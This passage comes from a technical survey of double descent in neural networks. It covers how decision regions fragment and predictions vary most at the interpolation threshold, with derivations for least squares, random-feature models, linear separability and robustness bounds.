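A network can also pass through the threshold during a single training run. Mouton and colleagues counted regions over 1,000 passes through the training data for networks of width 4, 10 and 64, trained with and without wrong labels. The count was very low before training. After the first pass, it broadly tracked the validation error, measured on photographs held out from training. When the networks with wrong labels began to do worse on these photographs than those without, the region counts of the two groups also separated, even though the regions were counted only on planes through training photographs.

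Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, studied longer training runs of standard-size networks. They divided training into three phases: learning general patterns, memorizing atypical or mislabeled examples, and continuing to change after fitting all the training examples. They counted regions only for clean labels, in the network's final output and in simple linear classifiers trained on its intermediate layers.

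The count changed little during training for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. For a ResNet-18 on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house-number digits, it rose while the network memorized atypical examples and then leveled off. A large vision transformer on CIFAR-10 behaved similarly, and with Adam its count fell somewhat before settling. Sharon and Dar attribute the variation to the implicit biases of architectures and optimizers toward different solutions.

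The rise during memorization is consistent with the width sweep, where planes are most fragmented while a network is fitting its last difficult examples. But widening a network past the threshold removes most of the extra regions, whereas training these networks past an exact fit left the count mostly unchanged. Clean labels may be part of the reason, since a standard ResNet-18 has little to memorize on CIFAR-10 and its count had little room to fall. Sharon and Dar also compared decision regions across epochs of the same run, which shows when a network's regions stop changing but not whether a second run would end with the same regions.

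### Work from 2025 and 2026

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the width sweep and counted regions or measured agreement across triplet planes, on images or any other data. Some recent work is relevant to parts of the finding.

*Memorization in image classification* (2026) compares separately trained models as they learn true labels, random labels and images of random pixels. With true labels, the models disagree little on either training or test photographs. With random labels, they diverge at first and then agree almost perfectly on the training photographs as they memorize them, but on unseen photographs they grow more confident and disagree more. When only the initialization changes, the models' predictions for a test photograph are spread evenly over the classes. Memorized examples therefore do little to determine the labels elsewhere in input space. The experiment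 doesn't vary width, so it can't show whether agreement would recover in wider networks.

*Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) again finds a peak in the classification error of individual runs near the threshold. Averaging the predicted probabilities of eight runs, each trained with a noisy form of gradient descent, lowers the peak. This would be expected if the runs misclassify different inputs, but it is indirect evidence about their decision regions.

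The closest result outside image classification is an older one. Gamba and colleagues trained Transformers of increasing width to translate French and German, and found that the sensitivity of the loss to small changes in the input rose and fell with test error. They did not count regions, and it isn't obvious how to do so for text, because two sentences have no halfway blend as two photographs do. A triplet plane for text would have to be constructed from the vectors that represent words inside the network, much as Mouton and colleagues constructed planes in the hidden layers of their image classifiers.

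## Why predictions vary most at the threshold in models that can be solved exactly

The variance of least-squares predictions takes a few lines to calculate, and it grows without limit at the interpolation threshold. In 1983, Breiman and Freedman worked out the case with fewer features than examples, and *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) added the case with more features than examples. Nobody can yet calculate from first principles how much a ResNet's predictions will change when someone retrains it.

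### The variance of a least-squares fit

Suppose each of n training examples has p features, all drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and the examples form the rows of a matrix X. The labels are y = Xβ + ε, where β holds the true weights and ε is label noise with variance σ². When p > n, infinitely many weight vectors fit every label, and we choose the one with the smallest norm (sum of squared weights). Gradient descent started from zero converges to the same solution.

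When p < n, the estimated weights are

β̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy = β + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε.

On average, the fitted weights equal the true weights, so there is no bias. The noise gives the fitted weights a covariance of σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹. For a new input with the same kind of features, the variance of the prediction is, on average, the sum of the variances of the weights, which is σ² times the sum of the p diagonal entries of (XᵀX)⁻¹.

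Each diagonal entry has a geometric meaning. Entry j is 1 divided by the squared distance from column j of X to the space that the other p − 1 columns span. A column has n entries, so n − p + 1 directions lie outside that space, and column j has an independent standard normal component along each of them. The squared distance is therefore a sum of n − p + 1 squared normal variables, which is a chi-square variable with n − p + 1 degrees of freedom. The reciprocal of a chi-square variable with d degrees of freedom has mean 1/(d − 2) when d > 2, and an infinite mean otherwise. Adding up p entries gives

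variance = σ²p/(n − p − 1) for p < n − 1.

When p > n, the same argument works with rows in place of columns. The noise contributes σ² times the sum of the n diagonal entries of (XXᵀ)⁻¹, and each row has p − n + 1 directions outside the space of the others, so

variance = σ²n/(p − n − 1) for p > n + 1.

The mean is infinite at p = n − 1, n and n + 1. The table gives the variance for n = 100 and σ² = 1, along with the share of the true weights' squared length that the fit misses.

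| Features p | Variance | Share of the true weights missed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 90 | 10 | 0% |
| 98 | 98 | 0% |
| 102 | 100 | 2% |
| 110 | 11 | 9% |
| 200 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 90% |

Each fitted model can have a finite error even when the mean error over training sets is infinite. At p = n, the distance from one row to the span of the other rows is the absolute value of a standard normal variable. It falls below 0.01 about 0.8% of the time, and the corresponding diagonal entry of (XXᵀ)⁻¹ is then above 10,000. Such training sets are rare, but they produce errors large enough to make the mean infinite. Away from the threshold, Belkin, Hsu and Xu prove that the error of one fitted model is close to the average with high probability when n is large, though their guarantee weakens as p/n approaches 1.

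The peak also appears when the number of features stays at 100 and the amount of data grows. The variance is about 1.0 with 50 examples, 98 with 98 examples, 100 with 102 examples and 1.0 again with 200. Adding 48 examples to the first 50 therefore makes predictions much less stable. According to *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020), early work by Opper and colleagues described the peak in terms of the ratio of examples to features.

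### How a small singular value magnifies noise

Two training examples are enough to show the cause. Let their features be (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), and let the true weights be (1, 0), so that both correct labels are 1. If noise raises the second label to 1.1, the labels differ by 0.1 and so do the second features, so fitting both examples exactly requires a weight of 1 on the second feature. For a new input (0, 1), the model then predicts 1 instead of the true value 0, an error ten times as large as the error in the label. If the noise had been −0.1, the prediction would have been −1.

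If we add a third feature, with value 1 for the first example and −1 for the second, and a true weight of 0, the two examples differ much more than before. The minimum-norm solution can then fit the noise with small changes to several weights, so the same label error moves the second weight by about 0.005 instead of 1. A small drawback is that the second weight comes out at about 0.05 even without noise.

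The singular values of X measure how much the training examples vary along different directions in feature space. Least squares divides the component of the labels along each direction, including its noise, by that direction's singular value s. The variance is σ² times the sum of 1/s² over the nonzero singular values. In the two-example case, the smaller singular value is about 0.07 and accounts for nearly all of the variance.

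For large random matrices, the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of XᵀX/n (the square of the smallest nonzero singular value, divided by n) is close to (1 − √(p/n))². With n = 100, this gives 0.086 at p = 50, 0.0026 at p = 90, 0.0024 at p = 110, 0.17 at p = 200 and 4.7 at p = 1,000. The eigenvalue shrinks as p approaches the threshold because each new feature makes the columns of X harder to tell apart, then grows because each further feature gives the examples another way to differ. *On the Role of Optimization in Double Descent* (2021) also finds, for gradient descent instead of the exact solution, that the smallest positive eigenvalue controls the error and that this eigenvalue falls and then rises as features are added.

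### Bias, and a peak without label noise

Past the threshold the variance falls, but a bias appears. With fewer examples than features, the examples determine the true weights along only n of the p directions, and the minimum-norm solution sets the weights to zero along the others. A random n-dimensional subspace captures on average a share n/p of the squared length of any given vector, so the fit misses on average a share 1 − n/p of the squared length of the true weights, as shown in the last column of the table.

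At p = 1,000, models from different training sets agree closely, partly because they all predict values close to zero. If β has squared length 1 and σ² = 1, the variance and the missed signal add up to 1.01, while a model that always predicts zero has an error of exactly 1. Low variance past the threshold is therefore not evidence of accuracy. Zhao cautions against applying this limit to deep networks, which can learn features instead of taking them as given.

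Two models trained on different data can disagree even when their labels contain no noise, because each training set captures different directions of the signal. Averaged over training sets, the fit recovers n/p of each true weight. At p = 200, a typical fit misses half of the squared length of β. This half consists of equal parts bias in the strict sense and variance between training sets, each a quarter of the squared length. Writers who hold the inputs fixed call the whole half "bias".

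Wider models can still be more accurate if the extra features are informative. Belkin, Hsu and Xu consider a label that depends on D features, of which the model uses p chosen at random. Because the features are independent, the omitted ones act exactly like additional label noise. In their example, D = 100, n = 40, β has squared length 1 and σ² = 1/25. Their formula gives an expected squared error of 1.04 with no features, about 26 with 38 features and 0.67 with all 100. If the model instead adds the most useful features first, the lowest error occurs at some p ≤ n, as in the classical account.

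Removing the label noise from this example lowers the error at 38 features only from about 26 to 24. Whatever the model can't represent acts like noise, as Nakkiran and colleagues suspected for networks. This may be why the ResNets in the clean-label sweep still showed a small peak in fragmentation. Belkin, Hsu and Xu also find an infinite error around p = n in a noise-free model built from Fourier series, and *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* (2026) extends the exact formulas for that model to noisy data.

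Deliberately wrong labels don't seem to prevent the second descent, even though they are cruder than normally distributed noise. Werner (2026), in *Double descent for least-squares interpolation on contaminated data*, simulated regressions with 50 training examples and up to thousands of features. In some of them, he corrupted between 10% and 50% of the training labels by adding 100 to each. With enough features, the minimum-norm fit predicted clean test data better than several methods designed to resist outliers. This may be partly because its weights shrink toward zero, which limits the damage a wrong label can do.

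### What a random seed adds

Ordinary least squares gives the same weights every time it is fit to the same examples and features. It therefore has no variance from the random seed, and can't explain why two ResNets trained on the same images make different predictions.

A random-feature model adds the missing ingredient, because the first of its two layers keeps its random starting weights:

f(x) = Σ aᵢ·g(θᵢ·x/√D), summed over P features,

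where x has D values, g is a nonlinear activation function, the vectors θᵢ are random and training adjusts only the weights aᵢ. The seed determines the θᵢ, and a new seed gives new features. The model also approximates a real network in the "lazy" regime, in which the weights stay so close to their starting values that the output is nearly linear in them.

d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues (2020), in *Double Trouble in Double Descent*, calculated how each source of randomness contributes to the error of this model when P, D and the number of examples N are all large. Without regularization, the variance from label noise and the variance from initialization both grow without limit at P = N, while the bias and what they call sampling variance stay finite. Past the threshold, the bias and sampling variance stay constant, and all of the improvement comes from the other two. The initialization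 variance eventually falls in inverse proportion to the width. Their derivation relies on the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that isn't fully rigorous, but simulations with D = 200 match it closely.

In their explanation, the model overfits two kinds of noise at P = N. One is the ordinary noise in the labels, and the other is the error that arises because the nonlinear features can't reproduce the true function exactly. That error depends on which random features the seed produced. With more features, the fit spreads both kinds of noise over many weights, and they largely average out.

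These results seem to attribute the peak to initialization and label noise rather than to the choice of training examples, but Adlam and Pennington (2020) point out in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition* that the attribution depends on the order in which one averages. Initialization seems to cause the peak if one averages over seeds first and assigns the remaining variance to the seed, while the training data seem to cause it if one averages over training sets first.

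Variance in predictions can come entirely from the interaction between the seed and the training set, meaning the variance that the two produce together beyond what each produces alone. Suppose that the seed determines a value a and the training set determines a value b, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and that the model predicts ab. The average prediction over seeds is 0 for any training set, and the average over training sets is 0 for any seed. Neither source explains any variance by itself, so the interaction accounts for all of the prediction's variance, which is 1.

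Adlam and Pennington split the variance of the random-feature model into terms for the seed, the training inputs, the label noise and the interactions among them. Only two terms grow without limit at the threshold, the interaction of the seed with the inputs and the interaction of all three sources. The first is present even when the labels are clean, and the second grows in proportion to the label noise, so noise raises the peak but isn't necessary for it.

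Their result is compatible with that of d'Ascoli and colleagues, whose terms are sums of theirs:

| Term used by d'Ascoli and colleagues | Components in Adlam and Pennington's decomposition | At the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Noise variance | inputs × noise, seed × inputs × noise | grows without limit |
| Initialization variance | seed alone, seed × inputs | grows without limit |
| Sampling variance | inputs alone | stays finite |

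The remaining components, noise alone and seed × noise, are zero in this model. "Sampling variance" in the table has a narrower meaning than usual, the variance that remains after averaging over seeds and label noise. Someone who keeps one seed and draws a new training set would also see both of the interactions that diverge.

The singular values help explain the interaction between the random features and the training data. Least squares inverts a matrix containing the value of every random feature for every training example. Whether this matrix has a singular value near zero depends on how those features line up with those examples. Changing either the seed or the dataset while keeping the other fixed changes the direction associated with that small singular value, so averaging the outputs of models that differ in either one removes the peak.

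The comparison between two ResNets holds the training set fixed and changes the seed. In the random-feature model, that comparison includes the seed's own variance and both interactions that grow without limit. Two copies trained on identical data should therefore disagree most at the threshold, as Somepalli and colleagues observed. The analogy is limited because ResNets learn their features and the calculation leaves out randomness from the order of the training examples.

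A peak in test error doesn't always imply disagreement between seeds. d'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli (2020), in *Triple descent and the Two Kinds of Overfitting*, held the size of a random-feature model fixed and increased the number of examples, N. With very noisy labels, test error peaked twice, once when N equaled the input dimension D and again when it equaled the number of parameters P. The peak at N = D comes only from overfitting label noise, as in ordinary least squares, while initialization also contributes to the peak at N = P. A small three-layer network trained on noisy labels showed the same two peaks. A more nonlinear activation function weakens the peak at N = D and strengthens the one at N = P.

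### From scores to labels

A classifier's label changes only when its scores change order, so a large variance in the scores need not change any labels. Suppose that a classifier is choosing between "frog" and "bird", and let the frog score minus the bird score at some input have mean m and standard deviation s across training runs. If the difference is roughly normal and m is positive, a run says "bird" with probability

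q = Φ(−m/s),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Two independent runs disagree when one says "bird" and the other "frog", which has probability 2q(1 − q).

| m/s | q | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 4% |
| 1 | 16% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 43% |

With two classes, the chance of disagreement can't exceed 50%, however large the variance becomes. The values of m and s are calculated across seeds with the data held fixed when comparing seeds, and across training sets when comparing training sets.

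In the least-squares table, the variance rises from 1.0 at p = 50 to 98 at p = 98, so s grows by a factor of about 10. If m stayed the same, an input's m/s would drop from 2 to 0.2, and disagreement on that input would rise from 4% to 49%. These figures are rough because, near the threshold, the predictions have heavier tails than a normal distribution.

A smaller increase in variance affects some inputs much more than others. If s doubles, disagreement rises from almost zero to 4% for an input with m/s = 4, but from 27% to 43% for one with m/s = 1. Most test photographs probably resemble the first input, while many of the blended images in a triplet plane probably resemble the second. This could explain why reproducibility across planes dipped in the clean-label sweep while test error showed no peak.

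More variance can even reduce the number of wrong labels, which is why the bias-variance identity doesn't carry over to labels. If "bird" is the correct label and m/s = 2, about 98% of runs are wrong and any two runs disagree about 4% of the time. Doubling s lowers the error rate to 84% and raises disagreement to 27%.

### When a linear classifier can fit its labels

The threshold also moves when the goal is to fit labels instead of numbers. However, a least-squares classifier, which codes the two classes as +1 and −1, fits those numbers and takes the sign of the prediction, still has to satisfy n equations, so its threshold stays at p = n. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* credits Duin with the first curves of this kind on real data, produced with an equivalent method.

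Logistic regression (linear classification with cross-entropy loss) only has to give each score the right sign, so it has to satisfy n inequalities instead of n equations. The threshold is the point at which the data become linearly separable, meaning that a flat boundary can separate all the examples of one class from all the others.

For random labels, a counting theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 gives the location. Take n points in p dimensions, with no special alignment among them, and let C(n, p) be the number of ways to label them that a flat boundary through the origin can produce. Adding one more point gives

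C(n + 1, p) = C(n, p) + C(n, p − 1).

Every old labeling extends to the new point in at least one way, and in both ways when some boundary that produces it can also pass through the new point. Requiring the boundary to pass through a given point reduces the dimension by one, which gives the last term.

Solving this recursion and dividing by the 2ⁿ possible labelings gives the probability that randomly labeled points are separable. It equals the probability that n − 1 tosses of a fair coin produce at most p − 1 heads. When n = 2p, the probability is exactly one half, because 2p − 1 tosses are as likely to produce at most p − 1 heads as they are to produce at least p. With 100 examples, the probability is about 2% for 40 features, 50% for 50 and 98% for 60.

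A linear classifier can usually fit 100 random labels with a little over 50 features, about half as many as least squares needs to fit 100 arbitrary numbers. At p = 50 the least-squares variance is only 1.0, so one loss function can be at its threshold while another is far from its own on the same data. Labels that follow a simple rule are separable with even fewer features, and adding wrong labels raises the threshold toward n/2. Nakkiran and colleagues saw a shift in the same direction when they trained deep networks with added label noise.

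Just past the separability threshold, very few weight directions classify every example correctly, and a few difficult examples determine which ones. A different sample can have different difficult examples and so a different boundary. But the predicted labels depend only on the direction of the weights, not their length, so the variance of the labels need not be infinite. d'Ascoli and colleagues note that behavior at the threshold differs between classification and regression, and *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* reports results that suggest some losses have no peak. Linear theory therefore gives better grounds for expecting a threshold in a classifier than for predicting how sharp its peak will be.

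### Whether the peak depends on how one counts parameters

In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar attribute the second descent to a switch in how the model grows, which is hidden in linear regression. They prove that when p > n, the minimum-norm fit gives the same predictions as ordinary least squares on n combinations of the p features. An extra feature adds a parameter to fit below the threshold. Above it, the number of fitted parameters stays at n, and an extra feature only improves the combinations.

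They tested this with random Fourier features on 10,000 MNIST digits, varying the number of fitted combinations and the number of surplus features separately. Adding combinations gave the usual U-shaped error curve, while adding surplus features only lowered the error. They could move the peak, remove it or create several by changing when they switched from increasing one to increasing the other. A second descent could appear even in models that never fitted their training data exactly.

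They then replaced the raw number of parameters with an effective number. A least-squares prediction at an input x is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights sᵢ(x), and their measure is

effective parameters = n × (average over inputs of Σ sᵢ(x)²).

The effective number of parameters on training inputs equals the parameter count p below the threshold and the number of training examples n above it. On new inputs, it rises and then falls as p increases, and test error plotted against it follows an ordinary U-shaped curve.

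The objection is a sound criticism of raw parameter counts, but it doesn't remove the instability. If the labels have noise variance σ², the variance of the prediction at x is σ²Σ sᵢ(x)². The effective number of parameters on new inputs is therefore the variance multiplied by n/σ², so a plot of variance against this number has to be a straight line. For the models in the least-squares table, it is about 100 at p = 50, 9,800 at p = 98, 10,000 at p = 102 and 11 at p = 1,000. The models with 98 and 102 features still change enormously from one training set to the next. The peak moves for a similar reason. Keeping fewer than n combinations discards the directions with the smallest singular values, which are the ones that magnify noise.

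How far the objection applies to deep networks is an open question, and Curth and colleagues deliberately limited their claims to other methods. In a width sweep such as that of Somepalli and colleagues, nobody deliberately switches from one kind of model to another at the threshold, but linear regression shows that a switch can happen unnoticed. Widening a network might add fitting capacity up to the threshold and, after it, mostly change which of many exact fits training selects. If so, parameter count would be a poor description of what changes, but two copies of the k = 10 network would still disagree, because they have the same width and comparing them doesn't depend on how model size is measured.

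An approach that avoids counting parameters is to look for small eigenvalues in the network itself. Singh and colleagues estimate how a trained network's loss on a new example would change if that example joined the training set. For a network with one output, trained to a minimum of its loss, they obtain a lower bound of the form

test loss ≥ training term + c / ((n + 1)·λ),

where λ is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. The factor c depends on how sensitive the network's output is to its weights and on how often new examples still have a nonzero loss gradient. In least squares, the Hessian is XᵀX/n up to a constant factor, so λ is the same small eigenvalue that causes the peak there. Singh and colleagues use random-matrix theory to argue that the bound grows without limit at the interpolation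 threshold.

Their derivation ignores terms of order 1/n² and assumes that a first-order approximation of the effect of adding an example is accurate, which is less certain when λ is very small. *On the Role of Optimization in Double Descent* conjectures that the smallest eigenvalue of a network's intermediate-layer features links the network's size to double descent, but cautions that this eigenvalue may not track size in networks as it does in least squares. Both analyses concern the size of the loss. A linear model with a huge variance still has a single flat boundary between two classes, so magnified noise can explain why a boundary moves between runs but can't by itself explain why it breaks into many pieces.

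## Why the regions of a neural network break into small pieces

A model has many decision regions only if the order of its class scores changes many times as the input moves. Suppose a model with two classes outputs one score and predicts "bird" when it is positive and "frog" when it is negative. A nonlinear score can rise and fall repeatedly between training examples, which a linear score cannot do, and the label changes each time the score crosses zero.

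### From steep swings to extra regions

Belkin (2021), in *Fit without fear*, illustrates these swings with random ReLU functions of a single variable:

f(x) = Σ wₖ·min(vₖx + bₖ, 0),

where vₖ and bₖ are random and fixed, and training chooses only the weights wₖ. The graph of such a function is a chain of straight segments. With 3 parameters, the curve is too simple to pass through every training point, but it is a reasonable fit. With 30 parameters, slightly more than an exact fit needs, it passes through every point and overfits in the textbook way. With 3,000 parameters it still passes through every point, but now it looks smooth, and the eye can't tell it from the curve with infinitely many parameters, which is a type of spline.

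Belkin shows the curves without counting sign changes, but these are easy to count for a polynomial. Take 11 training examples at x = −5, −4, …, 5, all labeled +1 except the one at 0, which has the wrong label −1. A polynomial with 11 coefficients is exactly at the interpolation threshold, and only one fits:

f(x) = 1 − 2(1 − x²)(1 − x²/4)(1 − x²/9)(1 − x²/16)(1 − x²/25).

Halfway between the examples, it takes these values:

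| x | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) | −0.33 | 1.64 | 0.18 | 3.00 | −8.87 |

The polynomial has to be negative around 0 to fit the wrong label. But it is also strongly negative at 4.5 and, by symmetry, at −4.5, where the nearest examples all have the label +1. It therefore cuts the line into seven regions. A cubic spline through the same points, which resembles the fit of a model far above the threshold, changes sign only once on each side of 0, so it has three regions.

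The same swings make the polynomial unstable. Moving the wrong label from 0 to 1 changes the score at 4.5 from −8.9 to 11.6 and shifts the unneeded negative region on the right to between 3 and 4. Here, a wrong label has large effects far from its own example, which causes both the many regions and the poor agreement between training sets.

Polynomials on evenly spaced points are an extreme case, and steep swings don't always create regions. Between 3 and 4, the original polynomial rises to a value of 3 and comes back down without changing sign. A score that stays close to zero can change sign often even if it ripples only gently. But low confidence alone isn't enough to create many regions, since the k = 4 network in the width sweep had low confidence and few regions.

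Belkin gives an argument for why the swings shrink in larger models. If a larger family of functions contains a smaller one, it also contains all of the smaller family's exact fits, so its smoothest exact fit must be at least as smooth as theirs. At the threshold there is little or no choice of exact fit, so training can't avoid whatever swings come with it. The argument depends on training picking the smoothest fit available, or something near it. Minimum-norm methods do this by design for the norm that they minimize, but for deep networks it is only a hypothesis. The argument also applies only past the threshold, so it doesn't explain why the swings grow as models approach it.

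### Required regions and unneeded oscillations

Label noise makes the peak in test error much larger, and Somepalli and colleagues consider two explanations. One is that a network has to create a region of the wrong class around each mislabeled photograph to fit it, and new photographs that land there get the wrong label. The other is that the boundary oscillates in ways that fitting the data doesn't require, as the polynomial does at 4.5.

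They favor the oscillations as the explanation. Their region counts already supported this, because networks far above the threshold fit nearly all the wrong labels with far fewer regions. To test it further, they measured margins by searching from each of 5,000 images in 10 random directions for the edge of the image's decision region. They averaged the distances for each image, then took the median over the images.

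The required regions grow as test error falls, whereas one would expect them to shrink if they caused the peak. From k = 10 upward, margins increased for networks trained with and without label noise, even when Somepalli and colleagues measured only mislabeled photographs. Plots of individual planes show the same change. At k = 10, a mislabeled automobile is just inside the boundary of a region of its wrong class, while at k = 64 it is in the middle of a region with smooth edges. The size of these regions therefore can't explain why test error falls over this range.

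At k = 10, the network has not yet fitted some of the mislabeled photographs, so their margins may describe regions of the correct class. As width increases, more of these photographs fall in regions of the wrong class, so comparing medians across widths also means comparing different kinds of region. A cleaner test would follow only the mislabeled photographs that the network fits at every width compared.

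Random directions are also a limited guide to real images. In 3,072 dimensions, a random direction typically has only about 1/√3,072, or 1.8%, of its length along any particular direction. If the nearest boundary is a flat surface at distance r, a random direction that reaches it typically does so after a distance of about 55r. These margins therefore mostly reflect how much random pixel noise it takes to change a label, and they don't measure how many new photographs fall inside a region.

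An example from Belkin shows that this number can be tiny even when the distances are not. In it, d + 1 training examples sit at the corners of a simplex (a triangle when d = 2, a tetrahedron when d = 3), one of them is mislabeled, and the prediction varies linearly between the corners. The wrong region is then a half-size copy of the simplex and takes up 2⁻ᵈ of its volume, which is 25% for d = 2 and about 0.1% for d = 10. If the wrong region grew to three-quarters size with d = 10, its volume would grow by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, but would still be only 5.6% of the total. So wrong regions can grow while adding little to test error, at least when inputs, unlike photographs, are spread evenly over the simplex.

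The two explanations overlap, because a wrong label can cause both effects. In the polynomial example, correcting the label at 0 turns the fit into a constant +1, which removes the regions near 4.5 and −4.5 as well as the one in the middle. The margin test is evidence that most of the extra error arises away from the mislabeled photographs, but those photographs may still cause it.

### How much label noise matters

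In *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of label noise in two width sweeps, one with a single-hidden-layer network on 4,000 MNIST digits and one with a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. In both, test error peaked higher with more noise. A very small peak remained on MNIST without added noise, which they suggest is caused by labeling errors in the original dataset.

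They also compared networks that differed only in their starting weights. For each test image, they found the nearest neighbor in one network's internal activations and then that neighbor's distance rank in the other network's. The information imbalance is twice the average rank divided by the number of images. It is close to 0 when the neighbors match and close to 1 when the two networks are unrelated.

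With noisy labels, the imbalance between hidden layers followed the test error, peaking near the threshold and falling toward zero in wide networks. The ten output scores also became nearly equivalent in wide networks when the labels were clean, but with noisy labels they continued to differ, and more noise made them differ more. In wide networks, the lasting effect of wrong labels is therefore mostly in the output scores. This needn't contradict the high reproducibility scores of wide networks, since the output scores can differ without changing which class ranks first.

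### How sharply networks fit their training data

Gamba and colleagues looked for steep swings directly, by measuring how fast the training loss changes when the input changes and the weights stay fixed. Their basic measure is the length of the gradient of the loss L with respect to the input x, averaged over the training examples:

J = average of ‖∂L/∂x‖.

They call this the Jacobian norm. It is large if a small change to a photograph would change the loss a lot.

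They also estimated curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes, using the norm of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input). They measured curvature only along slight changes in brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, because most directions in pixel space lead away from realistic images.

Both measures describe a single point, so Gamba and colleagues extended them to the area around each photograph. They decomposed each color channel into 32 components and deleted some of the smallest to make a slightly degraded copy. Deleting more components makes a copy that is farther from the original. They joined successive copies into paths and averaged the loss, accuracy, gradient and curvature along them. These random paths are unlikely to run into adversarial changes, so the results describe typical rather than worst-case sharpness.

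The main experiment used convolutional networks of widths 1 to 64, trained for 4,000 passes over CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels wrong. Gamba and colleagues left out data augmentation, batch normalization and explicit regularization to isolate the effect of width. The gradient and curvature peaked at the interpolation threshold and then fell rapidly. The loss at the training images approached zero past the threshold, but the loss along the paths peaked at the threshold before falling.

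Part of the fall in the gradient may come from growing confidence rather than a smoother network. With two classes and a score z in favor of the labeled class, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is the gradient of z multiplied by 1/(1 + eᶻ). That factor is 0.12 at z = 2 and 0.0025 at z = 6, so the loss gradient can fall by a factor of 48 while the score stays equally steep. The rise before the threshold probably comes from steeper scores, because a better fit to the training data makes this factor smaller.

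Accuracy along the paths avoids this problem because it depends only on labels. It rose steadily with width and didn't dip at the threshold. Fragmentation may have peaked there anyway because a triplet plane extends much farther from the photographs than these paths do. The average accuracy also includes photographs that narrow networks don't fit at all, so newly fitted photographs could raise it even while the regions around others shrink.

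Gamba and colleagues then separated correctly labeled photographs from mislabeled ones. Small networks fitted most of the correct labels and almost none of the wrong ones. At the threshold, the gradient and curvature peaked around both groups, and the peaks in the loss along the paths were considerably higher around mislabeled photographs. In the widest networks, the loss was nearly flat around both groups.

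The wide networks confidently predicted the wrong label over a large neighborhood of each mislabeled photograph. This contradicts a common view of how large models tolerate noise, in which the model fits each wrong label with a narrow spike and is correct everywhere else. The margin test, which uses random directions, also suggests that these regions grow, so their growth doesn't seem to depend on one choice of direction.

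On CIFAR-100, where test error can peak without added noise, both measures of sharpness peaked at the threshold with the original labels too. Gamba and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's complexity, as it has few examples per class.

Sharpness also changes with training time. In networks wider than the threshold of 15, test error, training loss and the gradient all showed double descent during training. In narrower networks, test error did not fall again within 4,000 passes, and neither did the gradient. The ResNets of Gamba and colleagues behaved similarly. Along the longest paths, their accuracy dropped and their sharpness rose considerably, but sharpness still peaked and then fell as width increased.

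### When smoothness doesn't help

If wide networks are smooth around wrong labels too, smoothness should sometimes do harm. Gamba and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100 by choosing 20 classes at random and changing 80% of the training labels in each. (They describe this as 20% of the whole training set, but 80% of the labels in 20 of the 100 classes is 16%.) They measured test error separately for the altered and untouched classes.

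Wide networks were again smooth around both correct and wrong labels. Double descent appeared in the untouched classes but disappeared in the altered ones. When most labels in a class are wrong, a new photograph is likely to resemble a mislabeled one, and a large smooth region around the mislabeled photograph extends its wrong label to similar photographs. Required regions can therefore cause a lot of test error when the noise is concentrated in a few classes, even if oscillations explain most of the peak when the noise is spread evenly.

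In another experiment, every CIFAR-10 training label was wrong. Sharpness still peaked near the threshold and fell in wider networks, although none could do much better than chance on new photographs. The peak thus seems to come from the difficulty of fitting the training set with limited capacity, whether or not the labels contain anything useful.

### A lower bound on steepness

A theorem that Bubeck and Sellke published in 2021 explains part of the link between size and smoothness. It concerns the Lipschitz constant of a function, which is the largest change in output per unit of distance between inputs. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, states their result, up to logarithmic factors, as

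Lip(f) ≳ ε√(nd/p),

for n training examples with d input values each and a model with p parameters. The bound applies to any fit whose training error is below the noise level by at least ε. It assumes that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that a function with limited slope is nearly constant over most of them, as in the earlier lemma about random pixels.

To get training error below the noise level, a function has to correlate with the random part of the labels. For any one function with slope at most L, isoperimetry keeps most outputs within about L/√d of their average, so the chance that the function correlates closely enough with the noise is at most about exp(−nε²d/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly eᵖ distinguishable functions, up to logarithmic factors, so one of them is likely to succeed only if p is at least about nε²d/L². Solving for L gives the bound, which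 is about ε√(nd/p).

CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, so nd is about 154 million. For the ResNets in the width sweep, the square root is as follows:

| Width k | Parameters | √(nd/p) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 275,000 | 24 |
| 20 | 1.1 million | 12 |
| 64 | 11 million | 3.7 |
| about 240 | 154 million | 1 |

Only the ratios between these values are meaningful. If inputs are scaled so that a typical one has length 1, the constants that Peter proves give a bound below 0.05 at k = 10. Two typical inputs are then about √2 apart, so fitting labels of +1 and −1 to them already requires a slope of 1.4. The theorem's numerical bound therefore adds nothing for a network of this size.

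The dimension d is also uncertain, because photographs vary in far fewer ways than 3,072 independent pixel values would allow. If 50 were a better value for d, a smooth fit would need about 2.5 million parameters, which the ResNet reaches at a width of about 30. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, prove a version of the law for inputs of limited size that doesn't assume isoperimetry, but it lacks the factor d.

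Having enough parameters also makes a smooth fit possible, but training might not find it. Wu and colleagues write only that such a fit potentially exists when p is of order nd. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues in which random-feature models remain sensitive to changes in the input no matter how many parameters they have.

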